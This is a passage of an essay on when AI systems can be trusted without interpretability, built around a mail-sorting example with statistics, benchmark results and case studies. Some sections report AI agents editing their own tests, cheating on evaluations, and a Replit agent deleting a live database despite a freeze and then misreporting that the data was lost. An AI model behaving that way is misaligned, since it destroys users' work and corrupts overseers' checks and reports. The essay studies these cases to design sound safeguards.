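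| Task | How to check one output | Is checking quicker than doing the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining an object in an image | Compare the line with the object | Yes, much quicker |
| Tagging a photo | Look at the photo | No, but both take a second |
| Sorting an email | Read the message | Hardly |
| Drafting a letter | Read the draft | Yes, except for facts the writer has to look up |
| Translating a notice | Compare the two versions | Yes, for someone who knows both languages |
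| Answering a factual question | Open the source | Yes, if the system gives a good one |
| Summarising a long report | Read the report | No, because something important may be missing |
| Writing a small program | Run it on cases with known answers | Usually |
| Forecasting tomorrow's sales | Wait | Impossible in advance |

A person who can check an outline, translation or program has little need to understand how the system produced it. For photo tags and email, checking the output amounts to doing the task again, so an explanation can't save much time. Interpretability could help most with summaries and forecasts, where people can't easily check the output. A summary could link each claim to a passage in the original report, which would expose invented claims but not omissions. Users can record how often the system's forecasts turn out to be right.

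Drafts are harder to check than they look, because a writer who notices the wrong tone at once may well miss a wrong date unless she already knows the right one. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people did three tasks with a chatbot that gave them plausible false information. The study contrasts users who skim a response and paste all of it with users who read it closely and copy only the parts they need.

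Programs are the clearest case of an output that people can check without seeing how the system works. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) fed random input to programs written by AI agents and to comparable programs written by people, and the AI-written programs failed less often. Random input exposes crashes well, but a program that doesn't crash can still add up an invoice incorrectly, so users also need test cases with known answers. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) warns that coding agents may change their own tests, so users should keep these test cases where the agent can't edit them.

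The case study follows a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used a coding agent to build a healthcare platform. She couldn't realistically have reviewed all the code. The study also cites research showing that even experienced developers control these agents mainly by instructing them, approving their plans and testing the results. A healthcare platform is not low-risk, but the same methods would suit someone who wants a script to rename her holiday photos.

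### When review is only nominal

A company can employ a reviewer and still get very little review. If the mailroom receives 3,000 messages a day, checking each one for half a minute would take 25 hours. To finish in a working day, one clerk would have to spend less than ten seconds on each message, and at that speed she would mostly be confirming the sorter's choices.

Fatigue probably makes this worse. With a 2% error rate, 49 of every 50 messages are already in the right folder, and it is hard to stay alert for hours while finding almost nothing wrong. The experiments don't measure this effect. Participants worked for an average of 13 minutes in the beer and book study and about 15 minutes in the study with factual questions. Someone who does the job all day may catch fewer errors than they did.

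Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. According to *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Balepur and colleagues found that coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. They lost most of their advantage when they later had to extend the program without the agent. A clerk who only approves the sorter's choices may similarly forget which supplier sends its statements under another company's name. Losing that knowledge matters little while the sorter works, but more when it breaks down.

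The company can't see any of this in its ordinary records, because a clerk who approves every message without reading it will be right 98% of the time, just like the network. To find out whether she is checking, the company could tell her that it will sometimes misfile messages on purpose, then misfile 50 over a month and count how many she moves. If she moves 10, her detection rate is about 20%.

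Review in name only does harm if people rely on it. A manager who believes somebody checks the junk folder may let the software delete everything in it every night. She would be more careful if she knew nobody was checking it.

### Cheaper protection than review

Since low-risk errors do little harm, a designer can often do more by making them easy to reverse than by trying to catch each one. The mail sorter can move junk instead of deleting it, keep it for several months, and give users a button that puts a message back. None of this requires anyone to understand how the sorter works. But an undo button helps only if somebody notices the error in time, and the law firm that lost its court order didn't.

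People can look for errors where they are most likely to matter. A clerk might spend two minutes a day reading the subject lines of 60 junk messages, and would probably find a misplaced order. With warnings about unusual messages, like the note about the odd apartment, she would know which ones to open. The apartment study also found that people corrected the visible formula's mistakes better when they had made their own estimates first. That remedy makes no sense for a mail sorter, because the clerk would have to sort all the mail herself.

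The company can also check a sample after the messages have gone out. In two hours the clerk can read 240 of the day's 3,000 messages. Even if she spots every error in them, she will catch only about 8% of the day's errors, so the sample is more useful for noticing that something has changed than for correcting individual mistakes. On a normal day she would find about five errors, and if the error rate tripled she would find about fourteen. She can also take her time over each message, since nobody is waiting for it.

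Reports from users cost even less, because people complain when an invoice goes missing and the company can trace what happened. But users report only the errors they notice. A customer who gets no answer to an order may phone, but a job applicant whose email went to junk will probably assume the company wasn't interested.

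## Can reliability be shown without looking inside the system?

Outside tests can show how often a system makes mistakes on cases like those tested, which is enough evidence for many low-risk uses. They show little about rare cases or later changes in conditions, and a system can pass them for the wrong reason. People sometimes discover such a fault by looking inside the system, usually because what they see suggests a new test.

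The case for the mailroom's neural network has so far depended on an assumed accuracy of 98%. If the company tested the network on 100 messages and found two in the wrong folder, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 7%, so the network might be worse than the forty rules, which misfile 6%. Twenty errors in 1,000 messages would narrow the range to between 1.3% and 3.1%.

### How much a clean record proves

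The company cares most about rare, serious errors, such as deleting a customer's order. Suppose it tests n messages and the network makes no such error. If the true rate of these errors is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They give it for n above 30.

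If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/n. So 300 trials without an error support a rate under 1%, and 3,000 support a rate under 0.1%. A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so one error in 300 trials supports only a rate under 1.6%.

The rule gives an upper limit, which is easy to misuse as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious figures can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose a deleted order costs $20 and the network has passed 300 trials. Multiplying $20 by the 1% limit gives an expected loss of $0.20 per message, the same as the cost of a human review. But if the company starts by assuming that every error rate is equally likely, its best estimate after 300 clean trials is about 0.33%, and the expected loss is about $0.07. Another common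 "neutral" starting assumption gives about half that loss. Because neutral assumptions can lead to conflicting decisions, the paper recommends using existing knowledge, which here might be the record of a similar sorter at another company.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that comparisons can go wrong in the same way. If the forty rules have passed 3,000 trials and the network 300, the upper limits on their failure rates are 0.1% and 1%. The network looks ten times as dangerous only because the company tested it less.

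### What the rule takes for granted

The trials have to be independent. If 300 test invoices come from ten suppliers who each use one template, the company has run closer to ten trials than 300, and ten error-free trials only support the claim that the error rate is under 26%.

The test cases also have to resemble the real ones. Summer Yue's email agent had a clean record, but it came from a test inbox, not her real one. Rare messages are a harder problem. A firm that receives two court orders a year would need 150 years to collect 300 of them. It could write 300 imitation orders in an afternoon, but the less they resembled real orders, the less useful the test result would be.

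The system and the conditions around it must also stay the same. When a vendor updates the network, the old version's clean trials no longer strictly count. Conditions can change even when the network doesn't, as when suppliers redesign their invoices. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals, because reliability can decline unnoticed as conditions diverge from those of the original test. The company can rerun last year's test messages after every update, but it also needs new messages, since last year's can't contain this year's templates.

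A reliability test needs a correct answer key. Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks, and in one of them 24 of the 50 airline problems had faults, so they kept only the other 26. The agents were significantly more accurate on the clean tasks. Their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely, because a wrong key makes an agent that is confident and right seem overconfident.

### Testing for more than accuracy

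A tester can also measure the other parts of reliability from outside. Rabanser and colleagues did so for 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general tasks, which involved browsing the web and handling files, and the 26 airline tasks with simulated customers. Each agent tried every task five times, with deliberate randomness set to zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also gave the agents five rewordings of each task, changed names and date formats in the tools, and introduced faults such as failed logins with a probability of 20%.

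Over those 24 months, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on the general ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some failed when a customer asked for the same thing in different words. The newer models' confidence matched their accuracy better on average, but on the general tasks they were no better at giving their wrong answers less confidence than their right ones, and a few were worse. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

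These results cover two sets of tasks, each with one way of connecting the models to their tools, so they don't show how well an agent would do in a mailroom. The testing method applies better to that setting than the results do. In an afternoon, a tester could reword 200 old messages and check whether they still reach the same folders, without access to the model's workings.

Systems with the same average accuracy can differ considerably. *EarthRecord* (2026) put 226 questions about satellite images to twelve models, three times each. Three of the models had almost equal average accuracy, as calculated from the counts.

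| Model | Average accuracy | Right all three times | Right once or twice | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 174 | 18 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | 164 | 36 | 26 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 80.7% | 154 | 49 | 23 |

GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash are equally good choices for a user who asks each question once. A user who wants to learn which questions to keep away from the system should prefer GPT-6 Astra, because it mostly fails on the same questions each time. DeepSeek Flash is better for a user who can ask each question three times and take the majority answer, since it was right at least twice on 190 questions, compared with 183 for GPT-6 Astra.

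The newest models are usually right, but still not every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Mistakes in seeing what was in a picture accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

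This drop is less alarming than it looks. A model that is right 97% of the time will answer four unrelated questions correctly in a row only about 89% of the time, so much of the fall may come from the stricter way of counting. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed, which makes failures more common than in ordinary use. A photo tagger usually processes each photo once, so its owner should care about the 96% to 98% figure. The lower figure matters more for an agent that has to get a long series of steps right.

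Rabanser and colleagues similarly advise that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An inconsistent suggestion is only annoying if a person approves each output, but every failure takes effect when the system acts by itself. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable acting on its own. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a trial to real work.

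In the mailroom, a tool that suggests folders would need the lowest score, and one that deletes messages would need the highest. This advice is sensible, but it depends on the person who approves the outputs catching errors, and the experiments on human review suggest that people often miss them. A company should find out how many errors its clerk catches before it lowers its standard because she reviews the outputs.

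### Passing the test without doing the task

Outside testing works only if a good score comes from doing the task well. AI agents sometimes get the score another way, such as by looking up the answer key. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements of how often agents do this, in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least across 25 scenarios, at 0.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated at a rate of 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It adds that most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own tests, which gives buyers a good reason to want independent ones.

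The rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a separate test by the Center for AI Safety, in which Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time and Grok 78%. In both tests, Opus 5.5 was among the models that cheated least and Grok among those that cheated most, so comparisons between models may carry over to new tasks better than the rates do.

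Gray Swan argues that cheating on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems where the stakes are higher, and that agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. How much this matters in a low-risk setting depends on what the system can do. A sorter that only picks a folder has almost no room to cheat, but an agent told to empty an inbox by noon could archive every message without reading it and still get full marks on a test that counts the messages left in the inbox.

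Cheating also casts doubt on tests of other abilities. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, describes an agent that scored about 98% on GAIA, the source of Rabanser and colleagues' general tasks, without solving any of the benchmark's tasks.

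Testers can catch much of this cheating without interpretability, because it leaves traces in what an agent does. NIST used an automated tool to search the records of past test runs and counted only the cases that people confirmed. In some of them, the agent had found information about the solution that it would not have had in real use. NIST accepts that its tool may have missed other cases. A record of which files an agent opened is still evidence from outside the system, and testers can't learn from it how the model works, but they can learn much more from it than from the final score.

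### Right for the wrong reason

The strongest case for looking inside comes from systems that score well without deliberate cheating but have learned the wrong thing. In the best-known example, from the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, according to Verma and Gill's summary of the work.

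Another model was a readable list of rules that a program had learned from the same kind of records. According to one rule, patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017) explains that the pattern was real, because doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be in great danger, often admitted them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. This earlier and more intensive care lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

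The researchers assumed that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern. They could perhaps have corrected it for asthma, but they chose logistic regression because they worried about other bad patterns that the rules had not revealed. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that when they later trained a modern additive model, patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease also appeared to be at low risk, presumably because these patients also got care quickly. The researchers believe that the network had learned this too, without anyone knowing.

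London, the philosopher who defends opaque medical AI, replies that the low figure for asthmatics was a correct prediction of their risk of death under the usual treatment, because the records came from patients who had received that treatment. A hospital could have used the prediction to find other patients who needed extra care. It was wrong only as an estimate of the risk without treatment, which the records could not show because every patient's outcome depended partly on treatment. London adds that with fuller records of who received which treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. He therefore advises using a system only for decisions it has been tested on.

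London is right about what went wrong, but his remedy depends on someone noticing that the two questions differ. These researchers had expert knowledge and good reason to be careful, and they noticed the difference from a rule they could read.

The same mistake can happen in a mailroom. Suppose the company trains a network to predict which messages will lead to a complaint if they wait, so that clerks can answer those first. Messages from the largest customer almost never lead to complaints, because the manager always answers them within the hour. The network learns that these messages can wait. It scores well on last year's mail and puts the largest customer's messages at the bottom of the pile.

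Image recognition has its own version, called shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training pictures but is otherwise unrelated to it. In 2016, the developers of LIME, the post hoc explanation method, deliberately created an example. They trained a system to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the system learned to detect snow instead.

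In a test of LIME, 27 people who had studied machine learning saw ten answers from a system that labelled pictures as wolves or huskies. Eight answers were right, but the system called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Ten of the 27 said they trusted the system, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After LIME marked the parts of each picture that mattered most to the system's answer, only three trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

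Two systems can also get the same scores despite having learned different things. In 2020, researchers at Google trained sets of image models that were identical except for the random numbers used to start training. The models scored almost the same on ordinary test pictures but differed much more on blurred or degraded ones. A company that used the ordinary test scores to choose one as a photo tagger would in effect be leaving its accuracy on poor-quality photos to chance.

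### Would better tests have found these faults?

An ordinary test could not have found the pneumonia fault. Testers usually set aside some of their records before training and then test the model on them. The patients in those records had been in the same kind of hospitals, where asthmatics got intensive care, so a model that rated asthmatics as low-risk would have scored well on them too. Adding more records of the same kind would have made the score more precise without revealing the fault.

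In each case, a different test could have found the flaw, and that test is simple once somebody has thought of it. Somebody could have compared asthmatics who received intensive care with asthmatics who didn't, if there were enough of them. The wolf test would have needed only a few dozen pictures without snow, and the Google researchers needed only blurred photos.

Reading a model is useful because it gives people ideas about what to test, even when they weren't looking for a problem. The OpenAI researchers, for example, thought of testing their small model on long nested lists after reading one of its circuits. People can also get ideas from a model's behavior. In the wolf experiment, 12 people suspected that the model was relying on snow after seeing two errors. Rabanser and colleagues reworded customers' requests and found that an agent fails when the wording changes. It is hard to imagine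 anybody discovering that by inspection.

Researchers found the asthma pattern in a different model trained on similar records, not by looking inside the neural network. This suggests a simple precaution for designers who want the accuracy of an opaque system. They can train a readable model on the same data, look through it for anything odd, turn each oddity into a test for the opaque system, and use that system if it passes. In the example of the largest customer, a short list of rules might well include "anything from this customer can wait", and the manager would see the problem at once. The readable model may miss patterns that the opaque one has learned, as the rules missed chest pain. That was reason enough for a hospital to give up the network, but it would hardly be enough for a mailroom, because the company has another way to find such faults.

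### Live use as a test

The surest way to test a neural network for pneumonia care would be to let it decide which patients to admit and count the deaths, which no hospital could do. A company can run the equivalent test on a network that prioritises its mail, because the mistakes are easily put right. If the network leaves the largest customer waiting, the customer phones by the afternoon, and the manager learns of a mistake that a test on last year's mail could not have shown.

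Low risk thus makes test data easy to collect. Each time a clerk drags a message to another folder, she supplies a test case with the right answer. These cases come from real use, so they are representative of it. At 3,000 messages a day, one day gives the company enough trials to support an error rate "under 0.1%", provided that every message is sorted correctly and the trials are independent. The company can also run a new sorter alongside the old one for a week, without using the new one's output, and check only the messages on which they disagree.

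All this requires people to notice the errors. If they notice and report a share s of them, then n messages without a report put the error rate below about

3/(n × s)

With 3,000 messages and one error in five noticed, a day without reports supports only the claim that the error rate is under 0.5%. If nobody ever opens the junk folder, nobody will notice the orders that end up there, and a year without reports proves nothing about them. A lack of reports can also make the system worse. If the company retrains the network on the assumption that every message nobody moved was in the right place, the network will learn its unnoticed mistakes as correct answers. Paul Christiano's argument that low-stakes settings are safer also relies on retraining, which requires somebody to recognise the errors.

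Frequent updates also limit the evidence. If the vendor changes the network every Monday, the company never has more than a week's experience with the current version. Five working days bring 15,000 messages, and if people notice one error in five, a week without reports supports the claim that the error rate is under 0.1%. That is enough for newsletters but doesn't help with court orders, which arrive only twice a year, so most versions will never receive one. The company would do better to send everything from a court's address straight to a person, using a rule that anybody can read.

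## When do small errors add up to a serious risk?

Small errors add up to a serious risk when many happen at once, when they keep affecting the same people, or when nobody notices them in time to correct the system. A setting can therefore be low-risk for each decision but not overall. This is the main objection to giving up interpretability where single errors do little harm, because the mailroom cost model is based on individual messages.

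### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In 2021, Paul Christiano called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Retraining can then correct a fault before it does much harm. When suppliers redesign their invoices, for example, the mail sorter does badly for a while. It recovers by learning from the clerks' corrections, so nobody has to foresee the redesign or understand how the sorter works.

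Christiano compares the system with an aligned one, meaning a system of similar ability that does what people want. He sets the goal that the total loss relative to the aligned system should be at most

O(ρk√T)

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the delay before retraining (counted in decisions) and T is the total number of decisions. The O means "up to a constant factor". The product ρk is roughly the most damage the system can do before retraining catches up with it.

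The loss from each decision is the value of what the aligned system would have done minus the value of what the system actually did, and the total loss is the sum of these differences. If the training problem is convex, which means that the errors form a single bowl and every step downhill leads towards the bottom, a system that learns a little from each decision can keep the total loss to the order of √T.

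Dividing by T gives an average loss per decision of about ρk/√T, which shrinks as decisions accumulate. Suppose a misfiled message costs at most $0.20, the sorter learns after every 100 messages, and the constant factor is 1. After a million messages, the average loss is at most $0.20 × 100/1,000, or $0.02. With a day's delay, k is 3,000 and the limit rises to $0.60, which is useless because no message can cost more than $0.20. The limit drops below $0.20 only after nine million messages, or about 12 years of working days. The real loss may be much smaller, but slow feedback weakens the guarantee.

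The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose training problems aren't convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them, since whatever makes training difficult also limits the best system anyone could train. The argument also depends on a good measure of what people want. The mailroom has one, because a clerk can read a message and see where it belongs. For many other decisions, the relevant facts may not emerge for years. Christiano suspects that a good measure will require a way to find out what a model knows, so even his low-stakes setting would need a kind of interpretability.

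He also warns that low stakes don't make a situation safe. Even if safeguards forced every big change to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, AI could still cause enormous trouble if people couldn't understand what it was doing, because things could get worse in a thousand small steps.

### Errors with a common cause

Two sorters that each handle 3,000 messages a day can both misfile 2% of them over fifty days. One misfiles about 60 messages every day. The other makes no mistakes for 49 days and then sends everything to junk on the fiftieth. Both get the same score in the cost model, but the second stops the company's business for a day.

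Real spam filters fail in this way. In April 2025, a machine-learning model at Microsoft began marking messages from Gmail accounts as spam, according to BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025). Earlier that week, a Microsoft model had flagged legitimate Adobe emails for two days, probably because they resembled spam, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. Microsoft fixed the Gmail problem by reverting to the model's previous version, and until then administrators could write rules to let Gmail messages through. Neither remedy required anyone to understand the faulty model, but a developer would need to know the cause to prevent a repeat.

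Monitoring helps because failures on this scale are easy to notice. Gmail's spam checks failed at a high rate for almost five hours on 24 January 2026. Google (2026) reported that automated monitoring alerted engineers within ten minutes and that users saw a warning on messages Gmail hadn't scanned. The cause was a flood of repeated requests after a temporary fault, so even a fully readable filter could have failed. In the mailroom, a running count of messages per folder would reveal the fiftieth day's failure by mid-morning.

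A company might also buy a second sorter and have a clerk check the messages on which the two disagree. If each misfiles 2% of messages and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one message a day. But if the second repeats half of the first's mistakes, 30 errors a day will not reach the clerk.

Some evidence suggests that language models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The two best sorters on the market may therefore be a poor check on each other.

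How much of this agreement is suspicious depends on how researchers measure it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. But forecasters who didn't know the answers and said "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, so a high correlation doesn't by itself show that the models share any other flaw.

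Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the multiple-choice results, allowing for some questions being harder than others. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. However, their method identifies hard questions partly by which ones the models get wrong, so a shared flaw can look like a hard question. When they applied it only to random forests, a family of models that should behave alike, they found hardly any similarity, but they found more after adding other kinds of model to the comparison. They couldn't determine whether the language models' excess agreement came from shared flaws or hard questions.

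The company loses the same 30 messages either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. A person will probably do better if the models share a blind spot, but may not if the messages are hard for everyone. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that commercial image recognition systems sometimes all failed on pictures that were clear to nearly every person who labelled them. That is a reason to have a clerk check a sample of messages even when two sorters agree.

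### Errors that hit the same people

When a voice assistant mishears a sentence, the user loses a few seconds repeating it. Someone it mishears ten times a day has to repeat 3,650 sentences a year. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in four parts of the United States. Most felt that speech technology took no account of their background and that they had to adjust constantly to make it work. They repeated themselves, over-pronounced words or switched to another way of speaking. Many knew that developers hadn't designed the systems for them but still blamed themselves. The survey measured people's experiences rather than error rates, so it can't show how common such failures are, but it does show extra effort and self-blame that an average error rate doesn't measure.

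The damage is greater if every system fails the same person. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures how often this happens by dividing the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. Suppose three employers use different screening tools, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the errors were independent, 0.1% of good applicants would be rejected by all three. If the actual share is 2%, the ratio is 20, even though each tool is still 90% accurate on good applicants.

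Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real résumés, in which each employer used a randomly chosen language model to select the top quarter of applicants for interviews. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if employers had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so the gap overstates the harm from shared errors. Still, the result gives companies a reason not to treat a misfiled job application as a minor error merely because the applicant can apply elsewhere.

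Email filters can also treat groups differently. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022), Iqbal, Khan and colleagues signed up 102 new email accounts for messages from political candidates during the 2020 US election. Gmail sent 67.6% of right-wing candidates' emails to spam but only 8.2% of left-wing candidates'. Outlook marked more left-wing emails as spam (95.8%) than right-wing ones (75.4%). One missing campaign email hardly matters to its recipient, but a filter that consistently favors one side across millions of inboxes could affect an election.

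The researchers discovered all this by comparing results for two groups, without seeing inside the filters. Any company can make the same comparison among its customers if it thinks of the right groups. Interpretability would be more useful for finding the cause, which would determine what Google ought to fix. Gmail marked a larger share of campaign emails as spam in weeks when more of them arrived, so the difference may come partly from how campaigns send email rather than from their politics.

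### Reusing outputs for weightier decisions

A low-risk output can become risky when somebody uses it for another purpose. If a speech recognition system transcribes "fifty" as "fifteen", the mistake causes brief confusion in a text message between friends, but in a medical record it may give the wrong dose of a drug. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) criticises the standard measure, word error rate, for obscuring this difference, since it only counts how many words are wrong.

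*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) gives two examples of higher-stakes uses. In job interviews that software scores automatically, commercial speech recognition is less accurate for people speaking a second language. In medical dictation, its errors include wrong drug names and doses. The recognition system may be as reliable as it was when it transcribed voicemail, but its errors can now have more serious consequences.

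The same could happen in the mailroom. A manager notices that the sorter counts complaints and starts using the counts to decide which products to drop. Later she uses them to set the clerks' bonuses. If the network files polite complaints under "orders", a mistake that used to delay a reply by half a minute now affects the clerks' pay.

A readable sorter might alert her, because she could see that it relies on words like "unacceptable" and misses polite complaints. But she would have to inspect it, and people who reuse a number seldom check where it came from. The company would do better to label the counts as unchecked, keep the original messages so that others can verify the counts, and require a new estimate of the harm errors could cause before anyone uses the counts for a different decision.

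### Harm that nobody notices

Retraining can't correct a harm that never appears in the data. If a news feed learns from clicks, each click counts as a success even if readers slowly become angrier or worse informed. More training makes the feed better at getting clicks. In Christiano's terms, the measure of what people want is wrong, so his limit on losses doesn't apply.

Iqbal and colleagues cite research by Epstein and colleagues showing that biased search rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences by as much as 20% without the voters noticing. Biased rankings could therefore have a large effect on opinions without anyone complaining. However, this research was on search results, and feeds may work differently.

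Some unnoticed harms are easier to find in totals than in single decisions. Suppose a drafting tool offers an unnecessary $1 discount in one of every 20 letters, and the company sends 3,000 letters a day. Each clerk sees only an occasional discount and approves it because it seems friendly. The company loses $150 a day, or $37,500 over 250 working days. An accountant who compared this year's total discounts with last year's would find the problem without reading the letters.

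The case for interpretability is stronger here than in the other examples, because when nobody complains, designers may have no error to investigate. If they could see that a feed favours posts that provoke angry replies, they would have a reason to study anger. But they couldn't tell from the model alone how the posts affect readers. To find out, they could give a random group of users a chronological feed for several months and compare them with users who kept the original feed.

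### Agents with too much access

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI coding agent from Replit. Coding with an agent is low-risk as long as someone can discard the result. But this agent could also change the app's live database, and it deleted records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. According to SaaStr, the business software community he founded, he had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

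The agent then told him that he couldn't recover the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. It also said it had "panicked" when its database queries came back empty, but that explanation deserves no more trust than its claim about the data. Rabanser and colleagues cite the deletion as an example of an agent that seemed capable in internal tests but failed in real use.

The agent's opacity made the deletion hard to predict, but the agent could delete the data only because it had too much access. According to SaaStr's account, the biggest problem was the shared database, since the agent was experimenting on the same data that the live app used. The freeze was only an instruction, and Replit had no way to enforce it. Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.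 These measures work whatever the agent's reasons are. Separating the databases reduces the most damage that one decision can do, Christiano's ρ, from the loss of months of work to a damaged test copy.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that autonomy makes opacity riskier because a person may not have time to stop a mistake that nobody predicted. They write mainly about weapons, but a database command also runs faster than anyone can read it. An interpretability tool that raised an alarm before the command ran could have helped, but only if it worked every time. Denying the agent permission to delete live data is simpler and more dependable, and a log of its commands would show afterwards what it had done.

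### Intellectual debt

A company that fixes each of these problems from outside may still end up with dozens of systems that work for reasons nobody knows. Zittrain compares this to borrowing in *Intellectual Debt* (2022). People get useful answers now and put off finding out why those answers are right, as doctors did with aspirin. The debt is often worth taking on, and Zittrain has no objection to people enjoying an AI-written pizza recipe without knowing why the toppings go together. But he worries that debts from separate systems accumulate and interact.

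In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon repriced their copies of a book about flies every day. One set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other set its price at 127.059% of the first's. Together these rules raised both prices by about 27% a day. If the cheaper copy started at $50, it would pass $1.7 million in about six weeks. A biologist found it at roughly that price.

This example supports Zittrain's point about interaction but weakens the case for interpretability as the solution. Each seller's rule was easy to understand, but the problem arose because neither seller was watching how the two rules interacted. A maximum price would have prevented it. The mailroom could have the same problem if a drafting tool answered complaints automatically and a customer's own AI system answered the replies.

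Zittrain recommends keeping a record of where people rely on answers they can't explain. For low-risk systems, this could be a single page that lists each opaque tool, what it may change, and which other tools or decisions use its output. The manager who wanted to base bonuses on complaint counts could at least check that page first.

### When the system keeps changing

Christiano's remedy for small errors is to retrain the system, but retraining creates a problem that Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls update opacity. It occurs when even experts can't tell why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input.

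People who work with a system learn when to trust it. The clerk knows that the sorter is good with invoices and bad with supplier statements, so she checks the statements. An update can make that knowledge wrong. Hatherley cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which updates sharply reduced the accuracy of people working with AI until they adjusted.

This can happen even when the new version is more accurate. Suppose the old sorter files 2,940 of the day's 3,000 messages correctly and the new one files 2,970. If the new one's 30 errors are all on messages that the old one got right, they are where the clerk has learned not to look. Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here it is 2,910/2,940, or about 99%, but the clerk may still miss all 30 errors. Developers can train for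 higher compatibility, but they usually give up some of the improvement in accuracy.

Common remedies for opacity don't help much. A post hoc explanation covers only the current version. Hatherley suggests a new kind of explanation that would compare two versions, but it would still be an approximation. Developers could publish a summary of each update, though this becomes impractical if they update the system every other day. Testing can show that the new version is better overall, but it doesn't show users which habits to change. Hatherley concludes that in high-stakes work an interpretable system may often be the best choice, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

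Frequent retraining lowers Christiano's limit on losses, but it also gives people less time to learn what each version does. This drawback matters only if someone relies on knowing how the system behaves. For ordinary messages, where errors do too little harm to justify review, the clerk has no checking routine for an update to disrupt, so frequent retraining is probably the better policy.

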